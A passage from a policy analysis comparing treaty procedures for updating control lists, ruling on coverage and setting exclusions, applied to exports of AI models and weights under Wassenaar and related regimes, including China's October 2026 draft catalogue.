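If members could try again each year with the same odds, a proposal would on average take about 1.5 years to pass at 1% and 2.3 years at 2%.

Real objections are not independent. A state that blocks a proposal one year will probably block it the next, so some proposals pass at the first attempt and others never do. Objections also come mostly from a few states. If one member blocked half of all proposals and the other 41 blocked nothing, only half would pass, but all of them would if the rules allowed a single objection. Allowing one objection would achieve little if several governments shared an interest in selling a product.

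The model also treats a proposal as fixed, whereas members negotiate. A state that dislikes an entry can often get a higher threshold or a new exclusion in return for its consent. The percentages therefore overstate how often consensus produces nothing, but they don't account for entries weakened in negotiation or proposals that governments never submit because they expect a veto.

Other members most often blame Russia. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) describes the regimes' 2024 changes as "restricted in number" because of Russia's behaviour. The Commission is not neutral here, and outsiders cannot count the proposals that Russia blocked. Members could still reach consensus on some changes, since the 2024 Plenary adopted the controls on sub-orbital craft and others on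 technology for making metal alloy powders.

EU states have added items without Russian consent. Their dual-use regulation lets the Commission amend the common list in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes. The Commission used this power for the further commitments that EU states reported on 23 May 2025, even though Wassenaar had not added the items to its own list. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes the additions as a response to risks on which the regimes could not agree unanimously.

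The 2026 update did the same. AEB lists new chipmaking equipment under entry 3B501 and new electronic components under 3A501. Both entries belong to a 500 series, which *EU updates dual-use control list*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, associates with items that lack consensus in the regimes. Some of the most important additions to the EU's list therefore no longer come from the Plenary. AEB also reports that the update added certain information-security libraries, which may matter more to software companies than anything in the Plenary chair's statement.

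To encourage such parallel controls, the United States introduced a licence exception in September 2024 for exports to countries with equivalent controls on certain emerging technologies. CSIS counts 11 eligible countries and 24 technologies, though not every country qualifies for every technology.

Even without the objector, the process was slow. The Commission argued for uniform EU controls of this kind in a January 2024 white paper, and they took effect almost 22 months later, in November 2025. In the meantime, France, Italy, Spain and other countries introduced national controls on their own dates. These controls also do not bind Wassenaar members outside the smaller group, so a buyer may still find a supplier inside the Arrangement.

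### How other treaties change their lists

Several treaties let members update a technical list without negotiating and ratifying a new agreement each time. They differ mainly in what happens to a state that objects.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules of chemicals that are subject to declaration and inspection. Under Article XV, a member that wants to change them sends a proposal to the head of the organisation that runs the treaty, who has 60 days to assess the consequences. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If it recommends adoption and no state objects within another 90 days, the change passes and binds every member 180 days after the official notice. An uncontested change therefore takes about a year. If a state objects, the proposal goes to a conference of all members, which can decide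 by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails.

The members changed the schedules for the first time in 2019. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, had poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the schedules did not cover. In October that year, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of such agents, and Russia later made its own proposal. An objection sent the joint proposal to the full conference, which adopted it and a revised version of the Russian proposal by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the joint proposal. Consensus may have been easier to reach because a two-thirds majority could have outvoted a state that held out.

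The delay did little to weaken the basic prohibition, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. Export-control systems have only a weaker version of this protection in catch-all controls, which depend on knowing what the buyer intends.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has different procedures for tightening an existing control and adding a new one. Members can adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They try for consensus, but as a last resort they can adopt an adjustment with the votes of two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which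 binds only states that ratify it. In 2016 the members used an amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, and it took effect in 2019.

This distinction would suit software. Members could require consensus to bring a new class of programs under control, but let a large majority adjust a number in an existing entry, such as a compute threshold. A state that agreed to an entry would know roughly what it was accepting, though a large enough change in the number could still bring its main software companies under control. Members could limit this risk by capping how far the number could move in one year.

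CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, lets members opt out of listings they object to. Two-thirds of the members voting at a conference can place a species under control, and the listing takes effect 90 days after the meeting. During that time any member can enter a reservation, and the others then treat it as a non-member for trade in that species. Japan has reservations for several species of whale.

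Reservations make it easier for states to accept majority votes, but they would weaken controls on software. A single member that declined to control a set of model weights could supply copies to the whole world, whereas the supply of whales under Japan's reservation is limited. The rules for trading with an objector would be more useful for software. If members required a licence to send the software to a state with a reservation, that state could still export what its own companies made but could not easily re-export software from other countries.

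The International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information about a country's nuclear work, delegates the decision further. Its two annexes list activities that a state must declare and equipment whose exports it must report. The Agency's 35-member Board of Governors can amend either list on the advice of a group of experts open to all member states. Changes take effect four months later, including for states that have no seat on the Board. The Board does not appear to have amended the annexes since it approved the model protocol in 1997, although nuclear suppliers have revised their own lists. Even an easy procedure is of little use unless someone is responsible for starting revisions.

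| Procedure | Who can adopt a change | Position of a state that objects | Time until it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar control lists | All 42 members | It can block the change | Depends on national law |
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | All members by silence, or two-thirds of those voting | Bound if it loses the vote | 180 days after notice |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Two-thirds of those voting, with majorities in both groups of countries | Bound | Six months after notice |
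| CITES species listings | Two-thirds of those voting | Can enter a reservation | 90 days after the meeting |
| Additional Protocol annexes | The 35-member Board | Bound if it has a protocol in force | Four months |

None of these procedures is fast enough for an emergency involving software. Even CITES, which has the shortest wait after a decision, normally requires proposals 150 days before the meeting. But the procedures show that states will sometimes accept changes they have not individually approved, as long as the treaty limits which changes are possible.

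### Listing first and agreeing afterwards

In an emergency, members could list an item provisionally and decide later whether to keep it. International drug control already allows this. Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the UN's 53-member Commission on Narcotic Drugs can require countries to control a substance provisionally while it considers a permanent listing.

For software, the procedure might begin when a government learned that a company was about to sell a model able to disable a common type of industrial controller. The government would confidentially send the other members a draft entry and its evidence. A small technical panel would have a few days to check that exporters could apply the wording and that it did not cover ordinary security tools. If two-thirds of the members then agreed, all of them would require a licence to export anything the entry covered.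 This requirement would last for, say, six months, and the entry would then lapse unless the members confirmed it by the normal procedure.

Confidentiality matters because companies could see from an open proposal what to export before the control began. CoCom's four-month notice period was tolerable for machine tools, which take time to build and ship, but the same notice could defeat the purpose of a control on software. With secrecy, though, the panel would hear little from independent researchers, who found many of the problems with the intrusion-software entry only after Wassenaar had published it.

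States also have reason to fear misuse. A provisional listing could hold up a rival's product for six months on weak evidence, and in such a fast-moving market the company might never recover its position. Members could reduce the risk by requiring a written technical case, barring a second provisional listing of the same item, and publishing the evidence once the control ended. A country with a large software industry would probably still want a veto, or at least a voting rule that made it hard for competitors to outvote it.

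Expiry dates make provisional listings easier to accept, but they would weaken a permanent list run by consensus. Under consensus, one member can block a new entry. If every entry expired unless all members renewed it, one member could also remove an entry that everyone else wanted. If each of 42 members had a 1% chance of blocking any given renewal, an entry would have only a 28% chance of surviving three renewals. The National Academies define a similar "sunset provision", which would end a CoCom restriction automatically unless members justified it again and agreed to keep it. A safer rule would require a review of each permanent entry after two years and keep the entry unless a majority voted to remove it.

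Delegating to experts would help most with numerical limits and definitions. Specialists could raise a computing limit every quarter without calling ministers or ambassadors to Vienna. Delegation is less suitable for deciding whether to control a new kind of software, because that depends on how much trade and research governments are willing to give up for security. Experts have no special authority on that question, and national experts may be following instructions from their governments.

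The EU's arrangement requires more consent than a simple transfer of power would. Its legislators gave the Commission renewable five-year authority to amend the list, limited that authority to commitments the member states had accepted, and kept the right to object to each change. Wassenaar members could give an expert committee similar powers over the parameters of existing entries, with an objection period of two weeks instead of two months. If a single objection could stop a change, each government would again have a veto, though it would have to use it openly and quickly. Requiring five or six objections would protect against serious mistakes and prevent any one state from blocking the committee's work.

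Adding items can also be made too easy. The 1909 Declaration of London divided goods into those that warring states could always seize at sea, those they could sometimes seize and those they had to leave alone. According to Evans, states could move items to a stricter list on their own, and during the First World War almost all trade became contraband. Governments under pressure have strong reasons to add items and few to remove them, so an emergency power needs limits on how many entries it can create and how long they last.

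Even a well-designed vote would achieve nothing unless national laws let governments apply the result within days. Some members could apply it by regulation, but others would need new legislation, and their parliaments might refuse to let a foreign majority impose a licence requirement on local companies.

Governments may be able to control a single closed model more quickly, without revising the list. Many catch-all laws let a government tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because of its end use or buyer. Because few companies hold the weights, the governments of perhaps two or three countries could send the necessary letters on the same day. The letters would not stop another developer from producing a similar model, but they would give the other members time to write a list entry that would.

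## Ruling on whether a program is covered

Once a list entry has become law, each Wassenaar member makes its own coverage rulings, which are decisions about whether the entry covers a particular program. Two governments can copy the same entry word for word and still rule differently, so one company may need a licence for a program that its competitor in another country can export freely.

### Who decides now

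The exporter first decides whether its product is covered by comparing it with the control list. If it applies for a licence, an officer at the national authority repeats the comparison, and customs officers may do so again at the border. Evans points out that the lists rarely name the product being checked. For example, a company sells an infrared camera, but the entry describes a detector by its material and the wavelengths it responds to. The Wassenaar Arrangement refers questions about national implementation to contacts in each member state, so an exporter in doubt has to ask its own government.

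In the United States, an exporter can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to classify a product. The exporter proposes a classification or explains what ambiguity kept it from reaching one. BIS has 14 days to reply, or 30 days if the exporter wants a broader advisory opinion. But the exporter cannot cite the classification as proof that the product falls under the Commerce Department's rules, because the product might belong on the State Department's list of military items.

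Courts usually get involved only after a suspected violation. In *United States v. Lachman* (2004), an American appeals court considered a control panel that a company had sent to India for a hot isostatic press, a machine that compacts materials with heat and gas pressure. The defendants argued that the panel was not "specially designed" for a controlled press because it also worked with uncontrolled ones. The court disagreed and upheld their convictions. It rejected evidence from the minutes of a 1975 CoCom meeting, where American delegates had told allies that the phrase meant equipment with a single purpose, a narrower reading than the one the government used to prosecute.

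EU exporters have one more safeguard. National authorities apply the common list, but a national court can ask the EU's Court of Justice what an entry means, and courts in every member state must follow the answer. A ruling usually takes more than a year and does not bind Wassenaar members outside the EU.

Some differences arise before anyone looks at a product. According to Evans, the Russian translation of the entry on unmanned aircraft also covered model aircraft, so Wassenaar's members agreed to add a note exempting them. Governments also classify source code differently. The UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) includes it in the definition of technology, while the Australian Government (2021) controls it as software, or as both software and technology. This matters because the lists apply different tests to software and technology.

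### "Specially designed or modified" and "required"

Wassenaar's lists control much software through the phrase "specially designed or modified", but do not define it. Other rule-makers have defined "specially designed" in different ways. The table applies three of their definitions to a navigation program that a company wrote mainly for missiles but also sells for survey drones.

| Source of the definition | Meaning of "specially designed" | The navigation program |
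|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | It has no other function or use | Not specially designed |
| EU guidelines on surveillance tools, applied by analogy | The listed use was the main purpose of its development | Specially designed |
| US rules on military items | It has properties "peculiarly responsible" for the listed performance, or is for use with a listed item, unless a release applies | Possibly released, if the developer intended both uses from the start |

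The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) gives the narrowest definition. However, it defines "modified" much more loosely for software, to mean that someone has intentionally changed the program to make it fit for a specified purpose, even if it remains suitable for others. The navigation program would therefore fall outside the first half of the phrase but could fall within the second.

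The EU definition comes from the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), which concern only unlisted surveillance tools. Even for these tools, the main-purpose test is hard to apply in some cases. SIPRI's Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta note that facial-recognition software often works on footage from visible cameras, which makes it difficult to call the surveillance covert.

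The United States adopted a new definition of "specially designed" for dual-use items in April 2013, effective that October, according to BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014). The definition starts by covering any software for use in or with a listed item, according to BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*. The federal regulation for military items, eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*, also starts with a broad test and then allows releases. The releases reproduced by FindLaw include general-purpose software and software that a company knowingly developed for both listed and unlisted products. The company needs documents from the time of development to prove that it did so.

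Technology is covered if it is "required" for a listed item. The British list defines "required" technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The formula for a lens coating that gives a military camera its range might qualify, but a general optics textbook would not, even if it helped an engineer design the camera. Under the definition, different goods may share such technology, so a civilian use would not exempt the formula.

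For AI, SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann would apply both tests by looking at how developers made the model, including how they labelled its training data. He would then ask how far the characteristics the model gained in training enable a controlled item to perform a particular function or meet a particular technical parameter. Arms producers often collect and label their own data or commission a proprietary dataset, which leaves clearer evidence.

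Checking how data was labelled is a sensible way to find evidence, but labels show what the developer intended, and whether information is "required" depends on what it contributes. A company could label a million images for a missile seeker and get no improvement from them, while a public collection of street scenes proved decisive. An authority that relied on intention would then control the labelled images and leave the street scenes uncontrolled.

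### One model, three exports

Suppose a British company makes a thermal imager for armoured vehicles. The imager is on the UK military list because it is specially designed for military use. The company wants to send a foreign customer one of three things: a general open-weight model that recognises objects in pictures, the same model further trained on the company's own labelled thermal images so that the imager can tell a tank from a lorry, or those images alone.

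The general model is the easiest case. Nobody designed or modified it for the imager. It helps recognise objects of every kind, so it is not peculiarly responsible for anything the imager does. The exclusion for material in the public domain would probably exempt it anyway. Two competent authorities should both find that it needs no licence under the list, though a catch-all control could still apply if they knew about the military customer.

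The fine-tuned model looks covered. The UK list controls software specially designed or modified for the operation of listed equipment, and the company modified the model for that purpose. The model can still describe holiday photographs, but that does not exempt it. Selling it for use with an ordinary commercial camera would not exempt it either, because another entry covers software that enables unlisted equipment to perform the military functions of listed equipment.

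Reasonable authorities could still disagree if the company had developed the fine-tuned model from the start for both the imager and a camera used by mountain rescuers. An American official could release the model from control under an entry that depends on the words "specially designed", because the company intended both uses. A British official could reply that the company modified the model for a military imager and that its other customers are irrelevant.

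Authorities might also disagree about the form of the file. Developers can store the results of fine-tuning as an adapter, a small file of changes that a user applies to the original model. The company could send only the adapter and let the customer download the rest. One authority might require a licence because the adapter is the portion that gives the imager its new ability. Another might object that the adapter cannot run without the model and so is not a program. The first reading is better, since otherwise any exporter could avoid the control by splitting a file in two. However, it treats the adapter more as technology than as software.

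The training data is the hardest to classify. A set of images contains no computer instructions, so it is not software. A strict authority could argue that it is technology required to develop the fine-tuned model, which is on the list. Without the labels, the model would not learn to tell tanks from lorries, and the imager would lack that function. A more lenient authority would reply that the entry for thermal imagers sets no level of recognition performance, so the data cannot be responsible for reaching it. It might add that other images would have worked as well. The lenient reading gives little weight to the words "characteristics or functions", but those words are vague enough to allow it.

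The UK list offers a third route by controlling "libraries" specially designed or modified for military use with listed systems. It defines a library as a collection of technical information that people or systems refer to in order to improve the performance of equipment. A set of labelled thermal images of tanks resembles such a library, but the finished imager doesn't refer to the images, because its model learned from them during training. An authority would have to decide whether a developer who trains a model on the images is referring to them.

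Disagreements like these matter because a buyer needs only one willing supplier. If each of Wassenaar's 42 authorities independently had a 5% chance of ruling that an entry did not cover a program, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would rule that way. The practical risk is smaller because most members have no company selling an equivalent product, but companies could move their development or sales to a lenient country.

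### Bodies that give common rulings

CoCom came closer than Wassenaar to making joint rulings. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (2008) describes how CoCom processed members' licence applications in the early 1980s. The committee compared each item with the list, which it read alongside interpretive notes, administrative principles, special rules and "developed practice". Members therefore at least found out when they read an entry differently. Wassenaar has no such review, as Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) note in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*.

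The closest working model is the Harmonized System, the international catalogue of goods that customs offices use to decide which tariff applies. The World Customs Organization in Brussels runs the system under a treaty whose members include more than 150 states and customs unions. Representatives of those members sit on the Harmonized System Committee, which normally meets twice a year.

A classification question usually starts when a trader disagrees with a customs office, or when two customs offices classify the same product differently. Only governments can take the question to the Committee, so a trader has to persuade one to do so. The organisation's secretariat prepares a paper on the product and the competing headings, and the members discuss it and, if necessary, decide by a simple majority vote. The decision counts as approved unless a member asks within about two months to refer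 it to the organisation's Council, where members can have it sent back to the Committee. In the mid-2010s, for example, the Committee classified a smartwatch as communication equipment rather than as a watch.

Formal disputes follow a similar procedure. The governments negotiate first. If that fails, they refer the dispute to the Committee, which recommends a solution. If the Committee cannot settle it, the dispute goes to the Council. Neither body's recommendation binds the parties unless they agreed in advance to accept it.

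The treaty binds its members to use the common headings and not to change their scope. The Committee's classification opinions and explanatory notes have less force, but they still matter in national law. Canadian officials must consider them by law, and the EU's Court of Justice treats them as an important aid that it may disregard if they conflict with the heading. This is probably why the system works tolerably well without binding rulings, since a customs officer who departs from an opinion has to explain the departure to a judge.

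Software would be harder to rule on than physical goods are under the Harmonized System. That system has a place for every physical good, and its rules include tie-breakers for goods that fit several headings, such as preferring the most specific description. An export control list covers only selected items, so an authority would have to decide whether a program belongs on it at all. Mistakes would also be harder to correct, because a customs office can collect more duty later if it misclassifies a good, but an authority cannot get model weights back after wrongly letting them go abroad.

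### How courts and panels read old words

Tribunals that interpret treaties follow Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31, they read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of its object and purpose. They also take account of later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, later practice that shows such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law. If the parties intended a special meaning for a term, that meaning applies.

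Article 32 allows tribunals to use supplementary material, such as drafts and records of the negotiations, to confirm a meaning they have reached under Article 31. They may also use it to determine the meaning if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

A WTO panel applied these rules to ageing technical descriptions in *EC – IT Products* (2010). In 1996 a group of WTO members agreed to abolish tariffs on many information-technology products. A decade later, the EU was charging 14% on some flat-panel displays, 13.9% on some television set-top boxes and 6% on some machines that combined a printer, scanner and copier. The EU argued that its promises did not cover these newer devices. The United States, Japan and Taiwan brought a case against it.

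The agreement described set-top boxes as including a modem for internet access. EU guidance excluded boxes that connected by newer means, such as Ethernet or a wireless network, and boxes with a hard disk for recording programmes. The panel rejected both exclusions. It found that the word "modem", in its ordinary meaning and context, was not limited to older devices, and that adding a recording function did not automatically make a set-top box a different product.

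For the multifunction machines, the EU relied on a tariff heading for photocopiers. The panel concluded that scanning a page and printing the resulting file was not photocopying as the heading described it. It also found that the EU could not tax a computer display merely because it had a socket for receiving pictures from other devices. In each case the panel compared what the product did with the words of the promise, rather than assuming that the promise covered every later invention or excluded any device that did not exist in 1996.

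The same method would help with software. A panel could ask whether "modified", in its ordinary meaning, covers fine-tuning, without asking whether the drafters knew of the technique. But while a broad reading removed a tariff in *EC – IT Products*, under export control law it can make a past export a crime, and criminal courts in many countries resolve real ambiguity in favour of the accused.

The Vienna rules apply only to agreements governed by international law. Wassenaar's members call their decisions politically binding, so the rules don't apply to its lists as law. Members could agree to use them as a guide, but some of the material the rules depend on would be missing or unhelpful. The Initial Elements are meant to prevent destabilising accumulations of arms and dual-use items without impeding genuine civil trade, so an appeal to purpose can support either side in a close case. Licensing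 practice is largely secret, and the practice outsiders can see often differs. The negotiating records are also confidential, and most exporters would not know what to look for, although the defendants in *Lachman* had minutes to show the court.

National courts apply their own country's statute or regulation and their own rules for interpreting it, and may give the international text little weight. If a new agency had treaty status, Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply directly to its list. But national judges would not have to interpret domestic law the same way unless the treaty or domestic law required it.

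### Designing a procedure for rulings

Wassenaar could start giving advisory rulings without a treaty. Members would ask a small panel of technical specialists whether an entry covered a program, and each authority could still disagree with the answer. The customs example suggests that this could work if authorities faced some consequence for departing from a ruling. Members could, for instance, require an authority that rejected a ruling to send the others its reasons within 30 days.

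Binding rulings would do more to stop buyers from seeking out the most lenient authority, but only a ruling that an entry covers a program would need to bind every state. As Evans explains, members generally accept that a state may add items to the common lists but may not remove them. By the same logic, each state could remain free to control a program under its own law after a ruling that the entry does not cover it. The disadvantage is that exporters in stricter countries would gain nothing from winning a case.

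Who may ask for a ruling affects which questions the panel hears. If only governments could ask, as in the customs system, an authority that benefited from a lenient reading would not ask. Letting every company apply directly could flood the panel with routine questions and encourage exporters to apply after a national authority had refused them. A compromise would let any authority ask about any program, and let an exporter ask once its own authority had ruled or missed its deadline. Companies should also be able to submit evidence about a competitor's product, since they may be the first to notice that a foreign rival needs no licence. A complaint that a government has knowingly ignored the list belongs in a different procedure.

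*EC – IT Products* took more than two years from the first formal complaint to the panel's report, and the EU had until mid-2011 to comply. A ruling that slow would be useless for an AI model, which may be obsolete within months. The American limit of 14 days shows that an authority can set a much shorter deadline for individual products, though a panel drawn from several countries would probably need about a month. Until the panel rules, exporters should need a licence, because a download can't be undone. If the panel misses its deadline, the decision should go back to the national authority, so that members can't hold up a rival's product by delaying the ruling.

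Other exporters can learn from a ruling only if it is published. The United States publishes some of its interpretations in *Part 770* of BIS's regulations. Software developers would resist publishing details of training data or unreleased models, and a full explanation might show others how to design around the control. Governments also have reasons for secrecy. Evans reported in 2014 that three supplier regimes had handbooks to help officials interpret their lists, but only the missile regime's was public.

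The panel could publish a short, anonymous description of the product and the reasons for its decision, and keep the technical file confidential. It could also publish invented cases like the thermal imager. Businesses asked for practical examples when the EU drafted its guidelines on surveillance tools, but Bromley and Maletta report that the final version has none. They suggest that officials and outside groups could develop real or fictional examples together.

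A published ruling will also become a precedent, whether or not the members want it to. This causes few problems for machine tools, because next year's machine often resembles this year's. But an AI developer can change a model in an afternoon. A ruling tied to one exact file would no longer apply after the next update, while one that covered every later version might cover a model with different abilities. BIS's *Specially Designed Decision Tool Glossary* separates a program's form (its design, logic flow and algorithms), its fit (its ability to interface with other items) and its function (what it does). Fine-tuning can change a model's function while leaving its form and fit almost unchanged, so a precedent on a model should depend mainly on function. The panel should state which functions decided the case, and the exporter should have to request a new ruling if an update changes them.

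Rulings can also change what the list covers without formally amending it. Draft EU guidelines in 2023 would have treated an item as specially designed for covert surveillance if it was "at least suitable" for that use. Exporters might then have had to treat many ordinary network products as surveillance tools, although the regulation itself had not changed. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, objected in its *Response to EU Commission Public Consultation* (2023) that the draft lowered the threshold and departed from established practice in some member states. The final guidelines adopted the main-purpose test instead.

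If the body revised its list by consensus but made rulings by majority, members that had failed to get a new entry past one objector would be more tempted to ask the panel to find that an old entry already covered the software. The customs system has a similar imbalance, since a majority can classify a product but a single outstanding objection can stop an amendment to the headings. Customs officials can tolerate this because a ruling usually affects only a few percentage points of duty. But a state might leave the arrangement if it lost a vote that made its largest AI company subject to export controls.

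Members could reduce this risk by letting the panel rule only on identified products and requiring it to show how the existing words cover each one. If a ruling would bring a whole class of software under control, or reverse what most authorities had been doing, the panel should send the question to the people who revise the list. For example, the panel could rule that a particular adapter, trained to help a military imager recognise tanks, falls under the present entry. But if it ruled that fine-tuning counts as modification for military use whenever an army might want the result, it would be creating a new control, which the members should have to adopt themselves.

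## Deciding exclusions and exceptions

A program that fits a list entry may still be exported freely under an exclusion, or with permission under an exception. Members agree on an exclusion once, and exporters then decide whether it covers their products, usually without asking anyone. Each exception needs its own decision. A badly written exclusion can do more damage than one bad exception because no official reviews the exports it allows.

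### What the Wassenaar lists leave out

The General Software Note, which the Wassenaar Arrangement includes in its lists, exempts three kinds of software:

- software that the public can buy from stock at retail, in a shop or remotely, and install without much help from the supplier;
- software in the public domain;
- the minimum machine-readable code that a customer needs to install, run, maintain or repair an item whose export a government has already authorised.

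A parallel note for technology exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. Members copy these rules into their own law, as Global Affairs Canada does in its guide to the Canadian lists.

Basic scientific research means work done mainly to learn fundamental principles, with no particular practical aim. This exclusion applies only to technology, so its value to an AI laboratory depends on whether the authority classifies model weights as software or technology. If they are software, a university cannot rely on the exclusion when it sends unpublished weights to a foreign colleague. If they are technology, the university can try to rely on it, but a model trained to write code or find security flaws has a fairly obvious practical aim.

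The public-domain exclusion exists partly because a control would be hard to enforce. Privacy International's *Open-source software* links the exclusion to one of Wassenaar's criteria for listing an item, which is whether its export can be controlled effectively. Requiring a licence to export a file that anyone can download would burden honest exporters and stop almost nobody else.

### Whether an open-weight model is in the public domain

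An open-weight model released under a permissive licence, which lets people copy, change and pass on the files, is almost certainly "in the public domain" as the Wassenaar Arrangement defines the term. The GNU Project, which develops free software, reached a similar conclusion about its own programs but added that no lawyer had checked it.

Many open-weight models have licences that restrict their use. Some forbid military use or require very large companies to ask for permission. Wassenaar's definition of "in the public domain" mentions only restrictions on further dissemination, so a model that anyone may copy but not use in weapons could still qualify. The case is weaker if the developer approves each person who downloads the model, especially if recipients may not share the files. Two authorities could treat the same licence differently.

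The exclusion covers software that its owner "has" made available, but the weights are private until the first upload. A strict authority could therefore treat that upload as an export of controlled software, while a lenient one would say that publication puts the weights in the public domain at once. Under the lenient reading, a developer could escape control by publishing its model, as it could under the American entry on closed weights.

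The retail exclusion probably matters less for open-weight models, since their developers usually give them away and the note covers software "sold" from stock. It could matter more for models inside commercial products. If a company sells a photo editor or coding tool that runs a model on the customer's computer, the whole package may qualify for the exclusion, even though a skilled buyer could extract the weights. SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann notes that military and security systems may use general-purpose models that developers sell off the shelf.

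### What members did about encryption

Members can remove a class of software from a general exclusion. In 1998 they stopped the retail exclusion from covering encryption and wrote a separate Cryptography Note for mass-market products. Free-software developers feared that the new rules would also restrict programs they gave away, but members kept the public-domain exclusion, and the GNU Project called the episode a false alarm.

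At first the new note exempted mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to try. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) followed a change at Wassenaar and opened mass-market treatment to products with longer keys. Strong encryption had become an ordinary part of commercial software, and keeping the 64-bit limit would have left web browsers under the controls.

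The Cryptography Note also requires that users cannot easily change a product's cryptographic functions. A similar condition for AI would exclude open-weight models from mass-market treatment, because anyone with the weights can train them further and remove the developer's safeguards.

Members could go further and say that the public-domain exclusion does not cover the most capable weights, so that a developer would need a licence to publish them, just as it would to sell them to one customer. This would not affect files already online, and developers outside Wassenaar could go on publishing. The rule might also fail in court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the US Constitution protects computer source code as speech. The argument may be weaker for weights, which are less readable than source code, but a government that required a licence to publish them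 should expect to face it.

Requiring notice would be milder than requiring a licence. The rules could require a developer to tell its authority 30 days before releasing the weights of a model above an agreed capability level. The authority could use that time to test the model and, if necessary, seek an emergency listing. The exclusion would still apply once the period ended.

### China's draft of October 2026

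China has proposed more explicit limits on what its controls cover. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and was open for comment until 15 November. It excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means.

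The draft bans exports of 14 of the technologies and restricts the other 26. It bans exports of AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code but only restricts those of AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, according to ifeng's *Ministry of Commerce Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data.

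The spokesperson said that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country. Installing a restricted model locally overseas counts as a transfer, but answering foreign customers through a website, an app or a programming interface does not, and neither does running a lightweight model on a customer's device. The table compares these rules with Wassenaar's, assuming Wassenaar had an entry covering the same model.

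| What the company does | Wassenaar's rules | China's draft, for restricted technology |
|---|---|---|
| Shares weights that are already public | Excluded | Excluded |
| Publishes new weights for anyone to download | Unclear | Licence, almost automatic |
| Answers foreign users through a website or programming interface | Probably not an export | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight model on a foreign customer's device | Licence, unless an exclusion applies | Outside the controls |
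| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence | Licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence | Automatic licence may be available |

Wassenaar's wording leaves open whether the first release of an open-weight model is an export. China treats it as one, so the developer must apply, but the government promises approval almost as soon as the application arrives. Officials would at least learn of a release beforehand. They could also use the procedure to refuse one if their policy changed, which may worry foreign companies that build on Chinese models.

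The exemption for lightweight models makes the line less consistent, because a copy of the weights still leaves China. It is probably a concession to makers of phones and other devices. Excluding access through websites and programming interfaces is easier to justify if the aim is to keep the technology at home. But a rule with this exclusion does little to prevent misuse, since a foreign user could still ask a hosted model to write malicious code. An international body that adopted this line would need another rule for dangerous services.

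Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology or license it for use abroad. They decide for themselves whether the draft catalogue covers what they are exporting. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, cites a report from an account affiliated with state media that the leading developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October. Foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registrations show only that the procedure can move quickly for companies the government supports.

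### How CoCom granted exceptions

Each Wassenaar member decides exceptions itself through national licences, whereas CoCom's members decided them jointly. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country applied to its own government, and a government that supported the sale took the request to CoCom in Paris. Every other member government reviewed the request, and delegates met once a week to give their governments' answers. A single objection was enough to stop the sale.

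According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, part of a 1987 study, CoCom's rules let governments license some items at their own discretion and promised favourable consideration for others. The rest needed a full review. Members could also attach conditions to an approval, such as a limit on the end use or a requirement to supply a less powerful machine.

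According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, CoCom approved 1,035 exceptions in 1978, about 20 a week. American exporters received 500 of them, although the United States had a reputation for wanting the strictest embargo. The value of approved exceptions had risen from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, or about elevenfold after adjusting for a rise of roughly 80% in American prices. Computers accounted for 23% of the value in 1971 and 63% in 1977, partly because American companies were often the preferred or only suppliers.

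The same study gives results for four years. The last column shows the number of pending cases divided by the average number of new cases a week, which is roughly how many weeks a request waited.

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Approximate wait in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 4.1 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 2.7 |
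| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 5.0 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 8.4 |

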